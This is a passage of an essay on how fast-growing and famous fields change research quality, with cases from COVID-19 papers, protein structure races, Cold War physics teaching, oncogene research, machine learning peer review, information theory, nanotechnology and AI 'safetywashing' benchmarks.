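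The matching was also incomplete. About 70% of the COVID-19 papers came from Asia and Oceania, compared with 31% of the earlier papers, because the epidemic began in Asia. Jung and colleagues expected quality to improve as the subject matured. They also warn that a checklist score doesn't measure whether a paper's conclusion is right.

Other comparisons agree with theirs, at least for the first months. *Following the science?* looked at four leading medical journals up to May 2020 and judged that 33% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, against 73% of the other papers. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, which covers some of the highest-ranked medical journals, also rates the COVID-19 research much lower in quality. Both compare COVID-19 papers with others from the same months, so a general decline in medical research during lockdowns can't explain the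 difference.

The main evidence on the other side comes from clinical trials. In *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023) compared 818 registered trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines with 844 randomly chosen drug trials from 2019. They set their analysis plan before looking at the data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The COVID-19 trials were more likely to have a control group (87% against 75%) and to assign patients to treatments at random (82% against 70%).

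The advantage disappears when the COVID-19 trials are compared with 839 trials on similar illnesses, such as pneumonia and influenza. Of those, 88% had a control group and 83% assigned patients at random. Fewer of the COVID-19 trials used blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment (45% against 61%). After adjusting for other differences between the trials, Smith and colleagues called their findings inconclusive, but thought that, if anything, they pointed towards better design in the COVID-19 trials. A registration shows only what a team planned, and plans made in a pandemic may have gone wrong more often.

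These results don't necessarily conflict. Only six of the 686 papers that Jung and colleagues assessed were randomised trials. A trial needs a sponsor, a detailed protocol and willing patients, and few people could organise one without experienced help, whereas a doctor with access to hospital records can write up a case series in a week. Quality may have fallen most in the kinds of research that are easiest to start, although none of these studies tested that directly.

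Even when individual trials were well designed, researchers collectively wasted effort. Jung and colleagues note that by the end of June 2020 researchers had registered 230 COVID-19 trials involving the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, after early claims based on limited data. Later trials found no benefit.

### How racing lowers quality

Experts can do poor work on a famous subject too, if they fear that somebody else will publish first. Hill has also studied this, with the economist Carolyn Stein. Their paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), starts from a scientist who can improve a project by working on it longer, but risks losing the credit in the meantime.

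In an invented example, a result is worth 80 points to its author after six months of work, 92 after nine and 100 after a year. If rivals publish first, it's worth half as much.

| When the author plans to publish | 10% risk of losing the race in each extra quarter | 30% risk in each extra quarter |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 80 | 80 |
| After 9 months | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| After 12 months | 90.5 | 74.5 |

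A scientist with few rivals should spend a full year on a paper, but one with many should publish after six months, even though the result will be worse. In Hill and Stein's model, the most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush the work that matters most.

Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database is unusually useful for studying quality because it gives every structure objective scores. One is resolution, the smallest distance that the experimental data can distinguish, which a scientist can't improve by clever writing. To estimate how promising a protein was, they predicted its future citations from what researchers knew before they started, such as the organism it came from and the number of existing papers about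 it.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were four percentage points (60%) more likely to attract a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. These figures imply that visible races were uncommon, involving perhaps 7% of proteins at the 10th percentile and 11% at the 90th. But scientists in this field can't see one another's progress, so they may hurry even when they have no rivals.

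Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results, though promising proteins might also be harder to work out. As a better test, Hill and Stein looked separately at structures from publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with promise for these groups than for other scientists, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

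Losing a race harms scientists less than they may fear. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten by a rival were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention.

Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better versions of the same structures. But improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Structural biologists could at least see which structures needed more work. In a young field with no agreed measure of quality, people may keep relying on a rushed result for years.

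Racing and inexperience need different remedies. A field can help newcomers by training them or pairing them with specialists, but this doesn't stop specialists from rushing. To reduce racing, it could give more credit to the team that comes second, or pay some people to do careful work whether or not they publish first, as the structural-genomics groups do. A famous field could therefore admit only excellent researchers and still see the quality of its work fall, because more people would be racing to answer the same few questions.

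COVID-19 research combined haste with inexperience, and the studies of methods can't separate the two because they did not compare virologists with newcomers. Jung and colleagues found lower scores among the case series and cohort studies that journals had accepted in under 13 days. That seems to fit haste better than inexperience, but how quickly a paper is accepted depends as much on whether editors and reviewers hurry as on whether its authors do.

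### When outsiders help

But there is also evidence that outsiders can be very good for a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area afterwards, while everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working paper version. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not worked in the area before. These additional papers drew on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

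The conflict with the pivot penalty may be only apparent, because these outsiders could have stayed close to their earlier research. An outsider here is anyone who had not worked with the star, including somebody who studies a neighbouring problem in cell biology. The distance that Hill and colleagues measured could be small for such a person.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive. Even after the leader's death, outsiders entered only areas where they could expect a reasonable hearing. The death removed an obstacle without adding any fame or money, so the field probably appealed most to people who already had an idea they wanted to try. A field that suddenly becomes famous lowers the same obstacle, but it also offers rewards to people who have no such idea.

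The best-known outsiders in modern science are the physicists who helped to found molecular biology. Max Delbrück, who trained in theoretical physics, began working on biology in the 1930s. In 1943 he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria published an experiment on why a few bacteria survive a virus that kills all the others. If contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean, as happens with any rare and independent event. If resistant mutants instead arose by chance before exposure to the virus, a culture in which one arose early would contain many of its descendants, and the variance would be much larger than the mean. The variance was much larger, which showed that bacteria mutate at random, as other organisms do.

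Francis Crick, another physicist, turned to biology after the Second World War. In 1953 he worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, a biologist who had trained under Luria. They relied on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin, a chemist.

Stories like these are a poor guide to the average outsider. Historians remember Delbrück and Crick because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the physicists who took up biology and achieved nothing. Even Delbrück was wrong about something important, since he had hoped that studying life would reveal new laws of physics. The pivot penalty has also grown since 1970, so a physicist making the same move today would probably find it harder. The doctoral students who had changed discipline were also no more likely than the others to be exceptionally successful.

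Still, in the successful cases, the outsiders brought a method or an idea from elsewhere and applied it to a question that the field already thought important. Luria and Delbrück did this with elementary statistics. NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a summary of the same research on star scientists, describes the newcomers in similar terms. Someone who brings only general cleverness, or who doesn't know which questions are still open, has less to offer.

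Newcomers seem to do better research with a partner who knows the subject. Delbrück worked with Luria and Crick with Watson, and Ioannidis and colleagues were most concerned about teams in which nobody had the relevant expertise. Students who wanted to change discipline faced about three-quarters less disadvantage in admissions if one of their referees published in the new field. The evidence for this is only suggestive, though, and such a letter may raise the committee's confidence more than the student's ability. A partner also doesn't guarantee good research, since Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty in all kinds of collaborations.

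Mistakes also have to show up quickly. Bacteria grow overnight, so Luria and Delbrück could repeat an experiment within days if they had misunderstood something. An outsider who makes a subtle mistake in an epidemiological model may not learn of it until long after their paper has influenced other people.

Outsiders also need time. Delbrück had been thinking about biology for most of a decade before the experiment with Luria, while the solar cell expert who wrote about COVID-19 among health workers had had at most about a year and a half.

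## How fast growth changes what a field teaches, reads and rewards

Delbrück had years to learn biology from people who already knew it. When a field grows quickly, its experienced members have less time for each newcomer and each paper, so they start to teach and judge more quickly. This can change a field's epistemic culture even if every newcomer is as able as the older members. The best-documented case is the teaching of quantum mechanics in American physics departments during the Cold War boom and bust.

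### Quantum mechanics in larger classes

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, gives only the probabilities of what will happen in an experiment. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this means. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the theory at Berkeley in the 1930s, to about two dozen students at a time. Oppenheimer presented it as an answer to problems that were as much philosophical as physical. He went through attempts to get round the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how it is moving, and showed why each one fails. The class did its first practical calculations only after that. Many students sat through the course more than once, and one went on hunger strike until Oppenheimer let her attend for a fourth time.

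Examiners also used to ask students how to interpret quantum mechanics. From 1929, doctoral students at Caltech recorded their examiners' questions in shared notebooks. In the 1930s, examiners asked them to explain the physical meaning of the theory and to compare observation in quantum and classical mechanics. In 1953, a student complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been no use, because the examiners had asked only for standard calculations. On written exams, essay questions about interpretation were still common at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and MIT in the 1940s, but standard calculations had replaced them by the mid-1950s.

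By then a first-year graduate course in quantum mechanics typically had 40 to 60 students, and the courses at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100. Kaiser compared lecture notes from different departments and found that when enrolment was three times as large, the share of time spent on conceptual puzzles was one-fifth as large.

Marking time would explain much of the change in exams. If an exam has five essays that each take 20 minutes to mark, a class of 12 takes 20 hours and a class of 100 takes 167. If it has five calculations that take five minutes each, the larger class takes only 42 hours. Stanford's physicists even considered true-or-false exams. Interpretation is also hard to teach in a lecture hall. Edward Gerjuoy, who had belonged to Oppenheimer's group, wrote that on these subjects "the baffled student hardly knows what to write down".

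The number of students also affected which physicists kept their jobs. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist whose research and teaching the department's chair considered more than adequate. The department had more than 200 graduate students, and the theorist's work on difficult points in quantum field theory didn't supply problems that a doctoral student could finish in a reasonable time. The chair had recently rushed through another physicist's promotion, largely because that physicist was good at devising such problems.

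Students therefore spent less time thinking about what the equations meant but became much better at using them. Kaiser says the change was "anything but a 'dumbing down'". Later editions of Leonard Schiff's standard textbook gave new graduate students problems that leading physicists could not have solved ten or twenty years earlier. A shared set of problems probably also helped new departments teach the subject well.

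### Was class size the cause?

Military work is a plausible alternative explanation, since many of the professors had helped to build the atomic bomb and still advised on defence projects, where people needed answers quickly. But Lothar Nordheim's teaching counts against it. Nordheim had directed the physics division of the Oak Ridge laboratory and would be working full-time on the hydrogen bomb by the autumn of 1950, yet that spring he taught quantum mechanics to a dozen students at Duke University much as Oppenheimer had done. His first lecture was about what the theory does to causality, and two more covered the double-slit experiment, which shows that particles can also behave like waves. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them that he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

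One professor is not much evidence. Nordheim taught the course in 1950, while the larger classes Kaiser compares it with date from 1952 or later, so fashion could have changed in between. Kaiser also had to estimate most class sizes from the number of doctorates each department awarded four or five years later, although his estimates match the actual figures wherever those survive.

The older, more philosophical style returned when enrolments fell, so a change in fashion alone does not explain its decline. Stanford took 37 new graduate students in physics in 1969 and only 16 in 1972. In the 1972 exam, 40% of the problems included essay or short-answer questions, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. Textbooks changed too. American physicists published 33 textbooks on quantum mechanics for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979, and only about 10% of their 6,261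 problems asked for a discussion in words. In one of these books, published in 1976 after enrolments had fallen, more than half did.

Military spending fell at the same time as enrolments, so the reversal does not rule out military influence. Comparing countries helps a little to separate the two explanations. In Britain and the Soviet Union, where physics enrolments also surged, textbooks had few discussion questions until enrolments fell. Textbooks in France, West Germany and Austria, which had no such surge, kept their long chapters on interpretation. France was also developing nuclear weapons, which counts against the military explanation, but physicists in continental Europe may simply have cared more about philosophy.

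The fate of individual books is weaker evidence. David Bohm's 1951 textbook began with several chapters on conceptual puzzles and did not reach the theory's central equation until page 191, whereas Schiff's reached it on page 21. Schiff's book had gone through three editions by 1968, while no publisher reissued Bohm's until 1989. But Bohm had refused to name names to a congressional committee, lost his post at Princeton and left the country, which could explain the difference even if class sizes had no effect.

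Class size was probably a major cause. Larger classes would explain Nordheim's course, which is hard to attribute to military work, as well as the reversal, which a steady change in taste does not easily explain.

### A journal too large to read

As the new physicists wrote papers, *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, grew from fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, began with two secretaries and one assistant and ended with a staff of thirty. In 1966 he compared the journal to a supermarket whose manager is hidden on the top floor, so that "lots of things are just done by routine rather than by human judgment" (quoted in Kaiser).

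Subscribers ran out of shelf space, so Goudsmit advised them to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. A physicist at Caltech who tried this reduced two feet of journals to a few inches. When the American Physical Society asked its members in the mid-1950s whether to split the journal by subject, most of those who replied said yes, but influential members of its council refused because they did not want to divide physics into compartments. The journal kept growing, and from 1963 it appeared in two sections. Two years later, members could choose to take only one section, and just 45% continued with both. In 1970 the journal split into four, and submissions stopped growing the same year.

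Physicists lost their view of the whole subject. In 1928 Berkeley expected its doctoral students to have a good general knowledge of physics. By 1951 the secretary of the American Physical Society complained that nobody could give the talk he had been assigned, on "the whole of physics". In return, specialists got journals they could actually read. For centuries, sciences have divided as they grew, so physics would have become more specialised anyway. But fast growth forced physicists to reorganise in a hurry, and they finished just as the pressure was easing.

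Crowding can also widen what a field studies. Social history made up 10.4% of American history dissertations in 1968 and 27.1% in 1978. Kaiser suggests that historians welcomed it partly because they had record numbers of students and needed many new topics. Kaiser adds that the correlation does not prove a cause, and the civil rights and women's movements had given historians other reasons to study ordinary people.

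### The cancer gene bandwagon

Working scientists, like doctoral students, need problems they can finish. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Fujimura argues that this need helped molecular biology take over much of American cancer research. The result was a *bandwagon*, in which many researchers take up a line of work largely because many others are doing so. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students and administrators and observed laboratories in universities and companies.

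Oncogene research grew out of the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. It also depended on recombinant DNA techniques, which let biologists test the theory by cutting, copying and moving genes. In the 1970s only a few specialists could use these techniques, but by the early 1980s a laboratory could order the materials by post and follow the recipes in a manual. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method for reading DNA, gave a gene to a student who had never used the method. Seven months later, the student had correctly read about 1,000 chemical letters of DNA.

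Standard tools therefore relax the limit that hands-on training, which Knorr Cetina saw among molecular biologists, puts on a field's growth.

Researchers used the theory to decide what to do with the tools. One told Fujimura that the steps were to identify a protein that makes a normal cell cancerous, clone its gene and read the gene's sequence. Fujimura calls such problems "doable", because a laboratory can solve them with the staff, money and equipment it can get, and somebody will publish the answer. The researcher admitted that the sequence might not solve the problem of cancer, but said it would "give some information".

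The National Institutes of Health awarded $5.5 million to 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million to 648 in 1987. Relabelling may account for some of this increase, since the agency had no category for oncogenes until 1983. But its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others already had, and because the jobs, grants and supplies were there. One graduate student switched from immunology after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it."

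Other work shrank. In 1983 the director of the National Cancer Institute said that the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years, and he defended the cut on scientific grounds. A senior scientist told Fujimura that young researchers needed quick data to win their first grant, so they avoided the hardest problems and each added a small piece to a "well-plowed field". The scientist thought this made their work superficial.

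There were large gains as well. Biologists could now study what individual genes did in animal cells, which earlier methods did not allow. Specialists in different areas could also use the same tools on their own problems. One scientist who studied how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to learn the techniques so they could test whether radiation altered the same genes. The central idea was also good. J. Michael Bishop, one of its main advocates, later shared a Nobel Prize for showing that the cancer-causing genes in some viruses come from normal cells.

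Nobody can say what the neglected lines of research would have found. Fujimura studied only one bandwagon and did not compare it with an equally attractive theory whose tools stayed difficult to use. The claim that standard tools explain the bandwagon is therefore plausible but untested.

### Why large fields keep citing the same papers

If newcomers mostly work on doable problems within an accepted theory, a field's most-cited papers should stay the most cited. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured how closely the ranking matched the next year's. A rank correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The expected correlation was 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers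 a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000.

Citations also became more concentrated. The figures for electrical and electronic engineering show how this happened as the field grew.

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the top 1% of papers | Share to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

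Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive papers were. A paper scores above zero if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. About 49% of papers scored above zero in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

They offer two explanations. Readers with too many papers to consider may make sense of each new one by relating it to a famous one, which encourages authors to write about famous papers. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete with one another and none gets enough attention to spread. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) called this hypothesis plausible.

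Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its best ideas. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tested this by accounting for subject and calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Growth from 1,000 papers to 100,000 is two tenfold increases, so size would explain about 0.18 of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields, which is a real effect but a good deal smaller than the main result suggests.

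In the supplement, Chu and Evans also test whether newcomers are responsible, by comparing citations by the same authors in electrical engineering as the field grew. When ten times as many papers appeared each year, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The size of the field when an author joined mattered far less than its size when the author was writing. So experienced researchers changed their habits too, as we would expect if the cause is the number of papers rather than the kind of people who arrive. But the comparison covers only one field, whose size and age increased together.

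A field can advance while its most famous papers stay the same. Molecular biology did, although its most-cited paper in every year from 1982 was a 1976 paper on how to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Researchers kept citing the paper because they used the same method, which made their results easier to compare. A new idea of equal value might go unnoticed, but we can't tell from citation counts how often that happens.

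### Machine learning in the 2010s

Machine learning has grown quickly since about 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits that they thought were becoming more common in its papers:

- presenting speculation as if it were an explanation;
- failing to find out which part of a new method had improved the results;
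- using mathematics to impress readers;
- choosing words, such as "reading comprehension", that suggest more than a system can do.

Researchers can avoid the second mistake with an ablation study, removing one component of a method at a time to see which ones matter. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a re-examination of several published improvements to language models. The researchers who reported them had credited new designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the models' settings. Once tuned, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best. As for mathematics, an experienced colleague told Lipton early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations, because they tend to convince reviewers that it is deep.

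They suggested that growth could encourage these habits by giving each reviewer more papers and lowering the proportion of experienced reviewers. An inexperienced reviewer may be fooled by an unnecessary theorem. An expert with too many papers may fall back on a mental checklist, and so favour formulaic papers over ambitious ones. Similarly, physics examiners with too many students turned to questions with standard answers.

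Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that they were speculating. They did not count how often the habits occurred, and they took their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers to avoid embarrassing junior ones. The examples therefore can't show that newcomers were worse. Drew McDermott had made similar complaints about AI research in 1976, long before this boom. Public attention could also do harm even if the field did not grow, since journalists and investors like papers that compare a program to a brain.

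The field had improved in other ways. Lipton and Steinhardt thought its standards for reproducing results were far higher than ten years earlier. Some early readers objected that quick, untidy research might make faster progress. For example, a famous image recognition paper that helped start the boom combined several techniques without testing them separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the tests would have taken a lot of computing power, and waiting for them might not have been worth it.

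### Reviewing 30,000 papers

The pressure on reviewers is much greater now. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, according to *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025). In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report 9,122 submissions for 2021, 21,575 for 2025 and 30,709 for 2026. Submissions grew eighteenfold in twelve years, whereas *Physical Review* took 23 years to grow about sixfold. Many alignment researchers submit to the same conferences.

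Some of this growth comes from AI tools that help each researcher write more papers, rather than from new people. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) finds that AI publications have grown almost exponentially over the past decade, while those in other areas of computer science, such as theory and systems, have grown fairly steadily.

If each paper gets three reviews and a proper review takes two hours, NeurIPS needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing in 2026. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that submissions have grown far faster than the number of people qualified to judge them, and that even a careful reviewer has only a few weeks. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) concludes that each paper gets less attention and that decisions have become more variable. These effects are reasonable to expect, but both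 sources are position papers that argue for reform, and the passages that describe a decline in reviewing do not measure it.

In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from NeurIPS, ICLR (another large machine-learning conference) and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, to test whether review quality had declined. They scored each review on how much it contained, whether it suggested changes the authors could make, and whether its criticisms referred to particular parts of the paper. For each quality they used one simple measure, such as the review's length, and one based on a language model. They found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review.

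This is the best evidence available, and it should make people more cautious about claiming that reviewing has collapsed. But a median can stay the same while the worst reviews get worse. A review can also be long, specific and wrong. A reviewer who pastes in text from a chatbot might score well on some of these measures. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not test whether reviewers noticed serious mistakes or recognised original work, the abilities that worried Lipton and Steinhardt.

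There is also no recent test of whether reviewers agree. NeurIPS last ran its two-committee experiment in 2021, and submissions have more than tripled since. Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation that reproduces the results from 2014 and 2021. In the simulation, papers that truly rank between the top 3% and the top 10% have a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews each. Eight reviews would raise this to 90% but take nearly three times as many hours.

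Conferences have begun to limit submissions. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows authors who have never published at a major venue to submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewing time. The newest authors make up 29% of the pool but lead 76% of the blocked papers, even though they are as able as everyone else in the model. The share of the very best papers accepted also falls slightly, from 91% to 89%. Arbuzov and colleagues favour a different system, and their figures depend on their assumptions about authors. But a newcomer can't have a past acceptance, so any rule that requires one will mainly restrict newcomers, however good their work is.

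## How fields guard their standards and their name

A limit on submissions reduces how much people in a crowded field have to read. Once the field's name brings grants, jobs and respect, its established members also have a reason to control who uses the name.

### Boundary-work

*Boundary-work* means drawing a public line between a field's real members and everyone else. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) introduced the term for the way scientists describe science to the public when they want authority or money. They choose the features that contrast best with a rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, since science is all of these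 things.

Gieryn expected specialists within science to use boundary-work against one another too. A group is especially likely to do so when it wants to keep authority and resources for itself, and it then tends to call its rivals "pseudo" or "amateur".

Gieryn's example is phrenology, reading character from the bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. Combe's theory held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe also invited the public to judge the evidence, while the city's anatomists insisted that only trained people could. The anatomists won, Combe failed to get a university chair, and phrenologists could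 not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts.

The anatomists were right about phrenology, but they also had reputations and posts to protect. So an exclusion can be right even when insiders gain from it. Whether insiders hold their own work to the standard they are defending is a more useful test than whether they gain.

### Shannon and the bandwagon

The mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory with a paper published in 1948, and the field became famous within a few years. The theory measures information in bits and gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry it without error. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine wrote that peace and security might depend more on information theory than on Einstein's physics. Shannon had seen a draft of the article and asked for a more modest opening, according to *TMI*, a chapter of the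 biography *A Mind at Play*.

Information theory attracted researchers from other subjects. *Information Theory and the Digital Age*, a history by Aftab, Cheung and colleagues for a course at MIT, reports that six of the 20 papers at the first London symposium on the theory, in 1950, were about psychology and neurophysiology. The third, in 1956, drew people from anthropology, animal welfare and political theory. One author proposed using the theory to study birdsong, because birds also have to communicate over noise. Some researchers were relabellers who added the words "information theory" to their work in the hope of getting funding.

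In December 1955 Louis De Rosa, chair of the engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its journal whether the group should expand into subjects such as biology and management or keep to communication by radio and wire. Shannon answered in March 1956 with a 573-word editorial, "The Bandwagon". He warned that the theory had been "sold, if not oversold" and that its prosperity could collapse overnight when people found that a few exciting words did not solve their problems. He thought many of the ideas would prove useful elsewhere, but only after slow work on hypotheses and experiments. He also told information theorists to raise their own standards and submit only their best work, after careful criticism by colleagues.

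Historians disagree about whether Norbert Wiener, the other famous figure in the field, agreed with Shannon in an editorial that June. Aftab and colleagues say he did, while Monoskop's *Information theory*, an annotated bibliography, treats the editorial as a rejection of Shannon's narrow focus. Wiener did complain that people were using the theory as a magic key. But he wanted a return to the "general statistical concept of communication" and objected to making the measure of information its one dominant idea. Aftab and colleagues leave out the word "general" when they quote this passage, so Monoskop's reading seems better.

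Elias (1958), an information theorist at MIT, was much harsher. In *Two Famous Papers*, he mocked a kind of paper that engineers kept writing, with titles like "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author notices that psychology can borrow the theory's vocabulary, announces that psychology now has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to psychologists. Elias suggested that such an author and a competent psychologist spend several years learning from each other. The second kind of paper was a failing of insiders. Its author replaces a hard problem with an irrelevant easy one and solves the easy one with impressive mathematics, only to recover results that others had published years before. Elias therefore criticized insiders as well as outsiders, at least in print, which people engaged in boundary-work often fail to do.

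Both histories describe the campaign as a success. *TMI* says that the editorials had the intended effect, and Aftab and colleagues describe a rapid fall in the number of "fluffy" papers in the journal, though neither gives a count. Other factors also helped. The purists held office in the professional group and decided what its journal published, and Aftab and colleagues found in Elias's files one paper after another that he had rejected as irrelevant. The armed forces, which paid for much of the research, wanted better communication and had little interest in research on birds. After Sputnik, engineers also needed to get faint signals back from space, where power is scarce, which gave them a practical reason to work on the theory's original problem.

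The backlash hurt capable outsiders. Aftab and colleagues conclude that it derailed serious attempts to apply information theory to other subjects along with the shallow ones. Some such work continued, since the purists controlled a journal and the field's name, but people could use the ideas without either. Monoskop lists histories of information theory in genetics, neuroscience, economics and urban planning.

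### Telling a new field from a new label

The name "nanotechnology" attracted far more money. It covers research on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and chemists and physicists had studied particles that small long before most of them used the word. In 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and other governments started their own programmes.

Stine Grodal's *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018) traces how five communities used the label "nanotechnology" from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials first defined it broadly, which helped them win support. As the money grew, university scientists and companies adopted the name for their own work, and the groups at the centre then tried to narrow the definition. A vague name is useful while a field needs allies but becomes a problem when many people want a share of its funds. Information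 theory went through the same sequence on a smaller scale.

Relabelling can make a field appear to grow when nothing else has changed. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers on very small particles every year, and the share that mention "nano" rises from 10% to 60%. A keyword search for "nano" will then find six times as many papers. To avoid this, an analyst can define the subject by what the researchers studied and apply that definition to the older papers too.

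Researchers who share a field's name may have little else in common. In *Multidisciplinarity, Interdisciplinarity, and Patterns of Research Collaboration in Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, Joachim Schummer (2004) examined co-authorship in more than 600 papers from nanotechnology journals. A new combination of sciences should produce unusually frequent collaboration across disciplines, but Schummer did not find this in nanotechnology. He found several separate fields that worked mostly within their own disciplines and shared little except the prefix "nano".

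In *How Interdisciplinary Is Nanotechnology?* (2009), Alan Porter and Jan Youtie looked at references instead and found that nanotechnology papers drew on a wide range of disciplines. They add that much of science now does the same, which weakens the finding as evidence that nanotechnology is a real field. The two results are compatible, since a chemist can cite physicists without working with them.

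Neither study can identify an individual relabeller. That requires comparing the same person's work before and after the name appears. The distance measure behind the pivot penalty could help. If a chemist's first "nano" paper cites almost the same journals as their earlier work, the chemist has probably changed only the label. A large change in the journals cited would suggest a change of subject. But the measure would mislead if all the chemist's colleagues had started to publish in new nanotechnology journals, because the chemist would then cite new journals for the same kind of work and appear to have changed subject.

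### Safetywashing

AI safety researchers can relabel a result as well as a subject. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so a company that has only made its model more capable may be able to report that the model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and investigated which safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, made this possible.

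They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 that varied most from model to model. This score captured about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their safety ranking, with higher always meaning safer.

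| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
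| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as hard to tell apart from capability as capability tests were from each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. The biosecurity correlation is negative almost by definition, because the benchmark counts knowledge as unsafe.

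The result can depend on the choice of metric. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It equals the calibration error plus a term that depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives a probability of 90% is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. In the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20.

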